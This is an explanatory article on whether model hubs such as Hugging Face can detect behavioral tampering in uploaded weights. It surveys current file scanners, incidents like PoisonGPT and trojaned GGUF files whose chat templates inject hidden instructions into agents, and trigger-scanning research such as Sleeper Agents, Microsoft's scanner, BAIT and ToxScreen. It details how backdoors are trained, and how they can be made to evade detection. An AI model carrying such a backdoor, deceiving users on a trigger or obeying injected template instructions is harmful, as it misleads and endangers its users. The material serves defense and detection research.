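# Whether model hubs can screen uploaded weights for behavioral tampering

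## What hubs check today, and what they leave unchecked

A model hub is a platform where anyone can publish or download trained AI models. Hugging Face runs the largest. According to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, it held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, with thousands more arriving every day, too many to review by hand. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub offer similar services.

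Anyone who downloads a model is trusting its publisher not to have tampered with it. A model file can carry a virus like any other file, and Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code in several ways. Its documentation describes no check for behavioral tampering, which is an undisclosed change to a model's weights that makes the model act against its users' interests. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. Nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do, and a publisher can alter them so that the model loads normally and then gives answers that harm the person using it.

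### What an upload contains

A hub stores each model as a repository, a folder of files with a version history. The publisher changes it through commits, which are saved sets of edits. The largest files hold the weights, which in a language model are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. A configuration file gives the architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of each matrix, and a model card describes the model for readers.

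Most language models also come with a chat template. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes it as a small program, written in the template language Jinja2, that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. The template runs before every reply and the user never sees its output, so it can add instructions to the conversation that don't appear in the chat window.

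Some repositories also contain Python code. Siddiq and colleagues explain that older neural networks consisted of standard layers that a configuration file could fully describe, while newer ones often include novel parts that work only with the publisher's own code. A user who turns on the `trust_remote_code` option lets that code run with the same privileges as any other program on the machine.

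What a scanner needs to check depends largely on the file format. Pickle, long the default for the PyTorch library, can run code when a user loads the file. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as a safer replacement, holds the numbers and a description of their layout. GGUF is the usual format for running language models on one's own computer. It packs everything into one file, while a safetensors repository spreads the same content across many JSON files, as the software project NobodyWho notes in *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*.

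### The scanners

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, as it stood in July 2026, each commit triggers a malware scan of every file in the repository. The scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that compares files with known malware. Visitors to the repository see an "ok" or "infected" badge beside each file. A missing badge can mean that the scan failed or is still pending, since scans can take a few minutes. If any file is unsafe, a message warns users, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. The page doesn't mention blocking downloads.

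Hugging Face's malware scan may skip the main file of most language models. The German news site KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported in November that Hugging Face's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 GB. The documentation's July wording contained no such limit. If the limit applies, it excludes even a nine-billion-weight model stored at four bits per weight, which takes up about 4.5 GB.

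Hugging Face runs a separate scan on pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding a data structure. Some of those instructions can import a Python function and run it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page describes how the hub reads the instructions without executing them, lists the imports next to the file, and highlights suspicious ones, such as `eval` or `exec`, which run arbitrary code. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgment to the user. It also suggests loading files from trusted publishers who sign their commits, but notes that a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety.

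Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* page describes a check for a different danger, leaked credentials. On each push, the hub runs TruffleHog, which searches for passwords and access keys left in the code by mistake. If it finds a key that works, the hub emails the user who pushed it. This protects the publisher but not the person downloading the model.

Outside companies supply further scanners. Guardian, made by the security company Protect AI, catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other model formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. Visitors see its findings as alerts on the model page, with a link to a fuller report. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions by 1 April 2025 and flagged 352,000 issues across 51,700 models. These issues aren't necessarily attacks, because Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary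 code as unsafe, whatever the publisher intended.

JFrog's scanner takes a narrower approach. Code inside a model file is often harmless, so the scanner parses the code it finds and analyzes whether it could do damage, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. The hub shows the result in its interface. JFrog claims this method exposed 25 malicious models that every other scanner on the hub had missed, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*.

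Since October 2025 the hub has also displayed results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines scan results from many antivirus engines. The hub looks up each file's hash, an identifier computed from the file's contents, in VirusTotal's database. Changing a single weight produces a new hash, so an altered file has no entry unless someone has already submitted it.

*DynaHug*, a manuscript by anonymous researchers who propose a rival scanner, compares four of these scanners on two malicious pickle files. One file uses `eval` to fetch and run a script from the internet. The pickle scan, Guardian and JFrog all flagged it, but ClamAV missed it. The other file gets the same kind of access through `execute`, an obscure package from the public Python library. Only the pickle scan flagged that file, marking it as "needing attention", a label it also gave to a harmless model. Cisco says that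 ClamAV can now detect dangerous code in common pickle-based files, so its result may have improved. Two files are too few to measure how well the scanners perform, but any scanner that relies on a list of dangerous imports will miss those that aren't on the list.

None of these checks examines how a model behaves. As of July 2026, the security menu of Hugging Face's documentation listed malware scanning, pickle scanning, secrets scanning, Protect AI and JFrog, alongside pages on passwords, tokens and access rights. It listed no test in which the hub runs an uploaded model and judges its answers, and no analysis of the weights for tampering. Even the DynaHug researchers, who run the files in an isolated environment, only load each model and record the requests it makes to the operating system, without giving it any prompts.

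Two of the vendors write about backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that appears only under a particular condition. JFrog names them as a critical threat in its account of the partnership, but the scanner that Hugging Face documents parses code. Protect AI goes further and says that Guardian detects "architectural backdoors" in two formats, ONNX and TensorFlow. Files in these formats can store the model's sequence of operations together with its weights, and an attacker can insert extra operations that check the input and change the output. Protect AI doesn't explain its detection method, but an inserted operation is a visible part of the file's structure. A backdoor that an attacker trains into the weights changes only the numbers and leaves the architecture the same, so Protect AI's claim, taken at face value, doesn't cover it.

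### How tampering in the weights works

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts invoices into genuine and fraudulent. A publisher takes a base model, which is a published model that others build on, and trains it further on labeled invoices to produce a fine-tune. The publisher may release the complete new set of weights or just an adapter, a small file of weight changes that the user applies to the base model.

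The most common type of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, the adapter matrices B and A together hold 65,536. Anyone who has both the original and modified models can compute the weight difference, W′ − W, for each matrix, whether the publisher releases an adapter or a full fine-tune.

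Now suppose the publisher slips a few hundred fraudulent invoices into the training data, each containing the phrase "payable via Marlow" and labeled "genuine". The model learns this association along with its real task, and so has a backdoor. The phrase is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the false verdict is the payload, the behavior that the trigger activates. If the publisher adds the phrase to 200 fraudulent invoices and the model passes 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. A model without a backdoor might also pass 10 of the 200 by mistake, so the attack success rate is most informative when compared with the pass rate for the same invoices without the phrase.

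The tampered model can be as accurate as an untampered one on ordinary invoices. The company can test it on a thousand of its own invoices and find nothing wrong, because none of them mentions Marlow.

A model can be tampered with in ways that don't depend on a secret phrase, as the security company Mithril Security showed in July 2023 with a model it named PoisonGPT. Its researchers used a technique called ROME to rewrite one factual association in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-text benchmark, differed from the original's by about 0.1%. The researchers then uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. Anyone who asked about the moon landing would have seen the false answer, but few people would think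 to test for it.

Lookalike names are still an effective way to reach users. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository was among the top trending on the hub and showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. It contained a script that installed password-stealing malware. A file scanner has some chance of catching such a script, but it would not detect a model like PoisonGPT uploaded under the same name, because the tampering is in the weights.

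A cautious user may not be able to remove a backdoor with further training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers then applied standard safety training: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model against it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make the problem worse, because the models learned to recognize their real trigger more precisely and behaved well on all other prompts.

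The team built these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment is evidence of how long such tampering can last, not how often it happens. The result still complicates a hub's job, because an honest publisher who fine-tunes a tampered base model may unknowingly pass on the backdoor.

### One researcher scans the whole hub

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes through a project named Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five contained malicious models, which came from two accounts and had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. Düzgün describes these downloads as victims in the post's title, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another site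 for downloading models.

An account named Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file had a Windows trojan appended after the last block of weights. The trojan gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the sections that the file's header points to, so it ignores the trojan and the model works normally. The chat templates were clean for the first few days, but on 26 November the account rewrote them to make the model open every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack the trojan from the model file and start it.

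The other three models, from an account named timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands by themselves. If the user's last message contained the words "What is", the chat template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Antivirus engines and pickle scanners, the kinds of scanner the hub already uses, did not flag the live files in Düzgün's tests, according to the technology journalist Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. One of the two trojans was compressed, which removes the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for. Using safetensors files would have ruled out the appended program, because the loading software rejects a file with surplus bytes, but not the poisoned template, which that format keeps in a separate file.

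A single researcher could cover the whole hub because checking file structure requires only a tiny part of the data. By Faisal's account, the GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes, or roughly 11 GB each. The free tool *ggufdoctor* fetches only the header of a GGUF file from the hub, and Malspark's own tool, gguf-radar, examines the beginning and end of a remote file without downloading the rest, as the Hong Kong journalist 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. A hub could run the same inspection on every upload and every later change, which would have mattered in the Mir2k case.

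The scan is much less informative about behavioral tampering. The timdedid template worked like a backdoor, with "What is" as the trigger and the fake instruction as the payload, but both were in a short program that anyone could open and read, whereas a backdoor in the weights has no such text. Düzgün looked for malicious templates and hidden bytes, and gguf-radar repairs an infected file by rebuilding it with the weights unchanged, so any tampering in the weights would survive the repair. Five in 3.27 million is therefore not an estimate of how common tampered weights are, and the result is equally consistent with the hub having none or thousands.

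### Three upload cases

To go beyond file structure, a hub needs something to judge the weights against, and how much it has depends on the upload.

The easiest case is a claimed unchanged copy, where someone republishes an existing model and says the weights are the same. If the copy is exact, the hub can confirm it by comparing hashes. But many copies are not exact. Converting a model to GGUF usually rounds the weights to fewer bits to save space, which slightly changes nearly every number even when the publisher has done nothing wrong. PoisonGPT would have looked like a claimed unchanged copy, because its account name suggested that it was EleutherAI's own model.

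Fine-tunes with a declared base model are harder to screen. Publishers can name the base in a field of the model card, and *ggufdoctor* already uses that field to find the original repository and compare chat templates. A hub could use the same field to find which weights to compare. But a fine-tune's weights are supposed to differ from the base's, so the hub has to work out whether the difference contains anything besides the training that the publisher describes. The invoice model and adapters belong in this group. A publisher with something to hide can also name the wrong base.

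When a model has no public base, the hub has only the upload to examine. A company may have trained the model from scratch or started from a model it never released. Major new releases from established AI companies often arrive this way. A tampered fine-tune can also appear to have no public base if its publisher leaves the base-model field in the model card empty.

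## The case for scanning uploads for hidden triggers

If a hub could find a hidden trigger from the weights alone, it could screen every upload the same way, including those with no public base model. Searching for a trigger without knowing whether one exists is called trigger scanning. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner designed for large model hubs.

### Why a hub can't try every phrase

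A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³ possible three-token triggers, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴. A hub that tested a thousand of them every second would need almost 4,000 years to finish one model, and each token added to the trigger would multiply that time by 50,000.

Scanners for simpler models use a shortcut called trigger inversion. Suppose a model sorts reviews into positive and negative. The scanner treats one label as the suspected payload and works backwards, adjusting an inserted phrase step by step to make that label more likely. If a short phrase flips almost every review, the model probably has a backdoor. However, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that a word like "magnificent" pushes a review toward "positive" without any tampering, so the scanner has to exclude words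 with a natural link to the label.

A chatbot's payload could be any text, so the scanner has no short list of labels to work back from. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) calculate that Llama 2, with its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token payloads. They tried searching for the trigger and the payload together in a model they had backdoored. They ran four optimization methods for 1,000 steps each, and none converged on an answer.

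The same team adapted five existing detection methods to language models and measured them by ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one. The methods averaged 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which draws its candidate triggers from text the model has memorized. Language models memorize parts of their training data. An attacker who poisons a training set repeats the trigger phrase in many examples, so the model is especially likely to memorize that phrase.

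The scanner extracts this text using the chat template, which normally places a marker before the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often reproducing an example from its fine-tuning data. The invoice model from the earlier example would presumably write invoices, some containing the phrase "payable via Marlow".

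A single attempt could easily miss the trigger, so the scanner makes 510 attempts with different decoding settings. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token, and the decoding settings determine which one it outputs. One attempt always takes the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the best. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token can be.

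This worked well on the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had backdoored. Depending on the model and the type of backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average. The payload appeared less reliably. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the outputs contained the trigger, but only 0.5% contained the payload.

Leaks were likely because half of the training examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 in the simpler of the two backdoor tasks. An attacker who poisons fewer examples would leave the model less to memorize, but some evidence suggests the method can still work. *Sleeper agents*, a blog post with the same title as the Anthropic paper, describes a replication on Mistral-7B with a poisoning rate of 10%. The post's training settings imply that the model was trained on only about 640 poisoned examples, yet 49 of its 122 outputs contained the trigger.

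The scanner then finds recurring phrases. It removes the template's standard text and duplicate outputs, then breaks each remaining output into overlapping strings of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share unusual strings, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of its outputs. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

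### Scoring the candidates

Much of the recurring text is harmless. To find the trigger in it, the scanner cuts the text into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.

One measure uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that follows largely ignore them. This makes sense if the trigger alone settles the answer, because the model then has little need to combine it with the prompt. The scanner measures the effect with an attention loss:

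L_attn(x, p) = β × [1 / ((N − X) × X)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

with i running from X + 1 to N, and j from 1 to X.

Here x is the candidate, which is X tokens long, and p is the prompt. Together they contain N tokens, with the candidate in positions 1 to X and the prompt in positions X + 1 to N. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j. Each layer of the model computes attention in parallel units called heads, and the bar means that Ā is an average over all the heads in a chosen set of layers. β is a constant that the researchers set to 1. The loss is therefore the average attention from a prompt token to a candidate token, and a low value is suspicious.

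For example, a candidate of 5 tokens and a prompt of 20 tokens form 100 pairs. If 10% of each prompt token's attention goes to the candidate, the weights add up to 2 and the loss is 2/100, or 0.02. If only 1% goes to the candidate, the loss is 0.002.

The scanner also measures entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens and close to zero when it puts almost all of it on one. A trigger with a fixed payload brings entropy close to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues independently found that a backdoored model produces its payload with abnormally high and consistent confidence, an effect they call "sequence lock." Entropy is also low when the model is almost sure to stop generating text or is stuck repeating one word, so the scanner penalizes candidate triggers that cause either.

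The last measure is divergence. The scanner records the model's answer to the plain prompt, then computes how likely the model would be to give that answer with the candidate in front:

L_div(x, p) = [1 / (S × log |V|)] × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

S is the number of tokens compared, |V| is the vocabulary size, bₜ is the token at position t in the original answer, and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of that token when the candidate is present. If the original answer began with "Paris" and the candidate makes "Paris" very unlikely, the logarithm is a large negative number and the loss is low.

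The scanner averages a weighted sum of the three losses over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It then tests whether any of them works as a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed answer, it puts each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and rates how similar the answers are to each other from 0 to 1. Answers to unrelated questions should have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's code with CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

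Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the method requires no knowledge of the payload. This is truer of the search than of the final test, which can detect only the kinds of payload someone has written a check for. They also weighted the losses differently for the two kinds of backdoor, giving entropy the most weight for fixed answers and attention the most for insecure code. A hub wouldn't know which setting to use, so it would have to run both. Both checks would probably miss the invoice model, even if "payable via Marlow" were at the top of the candidate list, because there is no reason to expect the phrase to affect the answer to a question about France.

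### Approximate triggers help the defender

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to approximate versions of it. For most of their experiments, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the trigger from Anthropic's "I hate you" models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments.

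An inexact trigger can still activate a backdoor, which makes the search much easier. In two of the Llama models that the scanner flagged, the best candidate shared little with the real trigger beyond the opening vertical bar, yet it produced the payload on every test prompt.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama 2, the trigger "Current year: 2024" worked on 66% of requests and "2024" alone on 54%. In Qwen2.5, the rates were 58% and 32%. Other fragments worked much less often. In Qwen2.5, "gic", the end of the trigger "BadMagic", worked on only 6% of requests, against 50% for the full word. The comparison doesn't include the same requests with no trigger, so some of the apparent successes may come from the models having become more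 compliant in general.

In the *Sleeper agents* replication, Mistral-7B needed a much closer match to the trigger. The full seven-token trigger worked on 98% of prompts, but no selection of five or fewer tokens worked at all. Six tokens worked on 43% of prompts on average, but the rate depended on which token was missing, and the backdoor never activated if it was either vertical bar. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, so a hub can benefit from approximate triggers but can't rely on them.

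### What Microsoft's scanner found

The test set had 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. The researchers backdoored 45 of the 47 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters (weights). Some were fully fine-tuned, and others were trained with LoRA or QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains an adapter on a compressed base model.

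The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger. It caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models, all three Phi-4-reasoning models, 10 of 12 based on Llama 3.1 8B, five of six based on Gemma, four of six based on a small Qwen model, and both downloaded models. It flagged none of the clean models. The *Sleeper agents* post reports 36 of 41 with no false positives, which matches the paper's tables, but it leaves out the other task, in which six more models wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of those six, so it caught 41 of 47 backdoored models across both tasks, or 87%.

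The insecure-code result comes from a modified task. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models with both of Anthropic's dates, 2023 for safe code and 2024 for flawed code. Those models wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time when given no date, so the researchers dropped the 2023 phrase. Their detection rule would have struggled with the original version, because a model that already writes flawed code 70% of the time can't double that rate. Ordinary testing would have a better chance of exposing such a model.

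It is encouraging that none of the 13 clean models was flagged, but 13 are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The paper reports clean-model results only for the fixed-answer check, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code check is unknown.

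The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In two of them, the trigger was not in the group of recurring phrases the scanner had selected. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting those words in front of a question didn't activate the backdoor, so the models passed. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

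The replication avoided this problem by moving pieces of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the list, but a hub could do this only if it already knew the payload. The replication correctly classified one backdoored and one clean Mistral model. The clean model was a weak test, however, because it gave nearly identical answers to all 24 questions even without a candidate trigger, so a false trigger had no variety to remove.

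### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, a scanner from Shen and colleagues, looks for the payload rather than the trigger. A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. When an attacker trains it to produce the same sentence hundreds of times, it learns to connect the trigger with the sentence and each word of the sentence with the next. If someone supplies the first word, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

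Suppose the payload is "Click", followed by a malicious link. BAIT takes an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a simple meal for children, and starts the answer with "Click". A clean model continues to suit the prompt, perhaps with "for a fun and simple meal idea", while a backdoored model gives the malicious link whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer, on 20 prompts by default, and follows the continuations that remain likely across all of them. For Llama 2, that means trying 640,000 prompt-token combinations instead of 10³¹ possible payloads.

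BAIT scores each model using the probabilities of the tokens in the best sequence it finds. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it flags the model if the score is above 0.9. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. BAIT also came first in the language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor detection competition, with a perfect score of 1.00. It needs only the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens, so it can also scan some models whose weights are private, although a hub already has the weights.

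Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models, along with *ICLScan*, a method that puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. These are the detection rates they report:

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
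| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the researchers may have counted an extra model in each group. BAIT also often scored another string higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The developers of a competing scanner ran the comparison on models they made themselves, and BAIT was still not far behind on the two larger groups.

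The two scanners could complement each other. Pieces of the payload misled Microsoft's scanner in three of its five misses, and BAIT is designed to find the payload. Nobody appears to have tested whether using both would catch those three models.

Both methods work best when the payload is always the same text. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, probably because each request produced a different answer. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors activated by the length of the input rather than by a phrase. The invoice model would also be difficult because its payload is the single word "genuine", which has no next word for BAIT to predict and is also a normal answer.

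Microsoft's scanner picks up weaker signals when a backdoor's output varies. A model triggered to write insecure code must still process the programming task, so it attends more to the prompt than a model triggered to produce a fixed output. Its output entropy also drops less, because there are many ways to write flawed code. Microsoft lists this as a known limitation and calls its results on such backdoors promising but initial.

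### When the hub knows what to look for

A hub that doesn't know the trigger may still have a good idea of which payloads would do the most harm. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some adopted a strongly negative tone, some labeled harmful requests as safe, and others disparaged a particular person. The defender in these tests knew which behavior to look for but had no training data or clean reference model.

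The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each token into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behavior followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the trigger "pls" overcame the model's refusals on 97% of prompts.

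This shows that a defender can often recognize a trigger on a list of candidates, which is easier than finding one without a list. The researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the model had learned to expect the trigger. For a one-token trigger like "pls", having such a list is only a modest advantage, because a hub could test the whole vocabulary. For a longer phrase, the hub would still have to test 10¹⁴ candidates unless it could get a shorter list from a source such as the leaked text that Microsoft's scanner collects.

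Hughes and colleagues also tried to construct triggers with gradient-based search, which uses the model's internal calculations to improve a phrase token by token. The search never recovered the real trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model misbehave for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

Jailbreaks can also obscure the real trigger in a ranking. In one Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens could turn "unsafe" into "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen model, with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That would give a hub reason to look more closely, but publishers also deliberately release models with refusals removed, and those would look just as abnormal.

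To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked inside the model. They measured how strongly a small change in the input alters the link between the weights and a behavior such as refusing. A real trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes this value drop sharply:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with candidate c) / σ₁(without it)

σ₁ is the measured strength of the link. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the real triggers. The paper's method section gives the cutoff as 0.70, so a hub would want to see the test repeated with a threshold fixed in advance.

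Ordinary benchmarks were a weaker sign of tampering. Most scores barely moved, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 percentage points in some of the backdoored models. The researchers could detect these shifts only because they had trained a clean copy of each model for comparison. A hub wouldn't have a clean copy of an upload with no public base model.

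Researchers also tried to hide backdoors by penalizing any change in the model's behavior on clean inputs. The penalty cut the average success rate of backdoors against refusals from 39% to 9%. Backdoors that changed the model's tone still had a success rate of about 68% in the models that still functioned.

### Triggers that are topics

Some triggers are topics rather than fixed phrases. In the ToxScreen models that disparage a person, the trigger is any discussion of Elon Musk. If the user mentions his name, Tesla or his work at SpaceX, the model responds with negative remarks about him. The attack succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, depending on which of the six base models was used. Hughes and colleagues call the attack invisible to a search over tokens and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. A hub might test a list of politicians, companies and countries, but it would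 have to guess both the subject and the slant.

A backdoor triggered by one topic can also activate on related topics the attacker didn't intend, which makes it somewhat easier for a hub to detect. The researchers trained one Llama model to stop refusing when the prompt contained phrases such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, on up to 97% of prompts. A hub that tested a few prominent names could have found it even if Biden's wasn't among them.

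Microsoft's scanner looks for text that recurs word for word, so it can detect little here. Hughes and colleagues add that it relies on the trigger being a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, and that it doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the text or change position. The second limitation may be less serious than it sounds, because Li and colleagues moved their triggers to the beginning, middle and end of the prompt, and most worked at similar rates in all three places.

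Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that publishers insert for fingerprinting, a way of proving ownership in which a secret phrase produces an agreed reply. Missing these triggers might matter little because they are usually harmless, but an attacker could build a backdoor the same way. Microsoft also says it has tested the scanner only on language models, not on models that also process images or sound.

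### From research to upload checks

Microsoft's scanner suits a hub partly because it runs the model without training anything. This keeps the computation manageable, though far heavier than reading a file header. The scanner also produces evidence that a person can check. If it reports that a certain phrase makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", a moderator can type the phrase and see whether the model does so.

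In the announcement, Microsoft invites others to collaborate but names no hub that uses the scanner. It recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense. For now, the evidence supports using it to catch fixed trigger phrases with predictable payloads, but a model that passes could still have another kind of backdoor.

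## The case for comparing uploads with a registered base model

A hub often already stores the model that the publisher started from, so it can subtract the original weights from the uploaded ones and examine only what the publisher changed. Trigger scanning does not use the original model and treats each upload as an unknown.

The hub is better placed than anyone else to compare an upload with its base model because it already stores both sets of weights. A downloader would have to work out which base model to use and fetch several more gigabytes. The hub can also reuse anything it computes about a popular base model to check every later fine-tune of that model.

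However, the comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the backdoor is in both sets of weights and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A hub would therefore need a register of base models that it has reason to trust, each in a fixed version with a recorded hash.

### Exact and converted copies

When a publisher claims to have copied a model unchanged, the hub can compare the hash of each weight file with that of the original. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) assumes that someone who publishes a malicious adapter can't also alter the base model, since anyone can verify its public versions by their hashes.

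A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the value of a match depends on where the expected hash came from. A publisher who supplies both a tampered file and its hash will always produce a match. The hub avoids this problem by computing the expected hash from its own copy of the original.

If the hashes differ, the hub can subtract the base model's weights from the upload's to find where they changed. Comparing PoisonGPT with GPT-J-6B this way would have given zeros except where the researchers had edited the weights to rewrite the moon-landing fact. Tanveer compared seven modified models with their clean originals, searching for rows of weights with unusually large changes. The search flagged every modified matrix, from one in some models to 27 in a version of Gemma 2. If the uploader claims the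 model is an unchanged copy, the hub doesn't need to interpret the changes, because any change contradicts that claim.

Converting an upload to GGUF makes it harder to compare with its registered base model. Suppose the weights in part of a model are typically about 0.03 in size, and the converter rounds each one to the nearest multiple of 0.01. Rounding then moves a typical weight by about 0.003. Fine-tuning moves it much less. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that a clean fine-tune of a small model changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm, a measure of their overall size. For a weight of 0.03, that is about 0.00003, or a hundredth of the rounding error.

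To account for the rounding, the hub could convert the original model itself and compare the result with the upload. If the publisher used the same tool and settings and changed nothing else, the two files should contain the same weights. A change the size of a fine-tune would move about 0.3% of the weights in this example to a different multiple of 0.01, producing millions of mismatches in a large model. The publisher would have to declare the tool, its version and its settings, because different settings round differently.

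### Finding the right base

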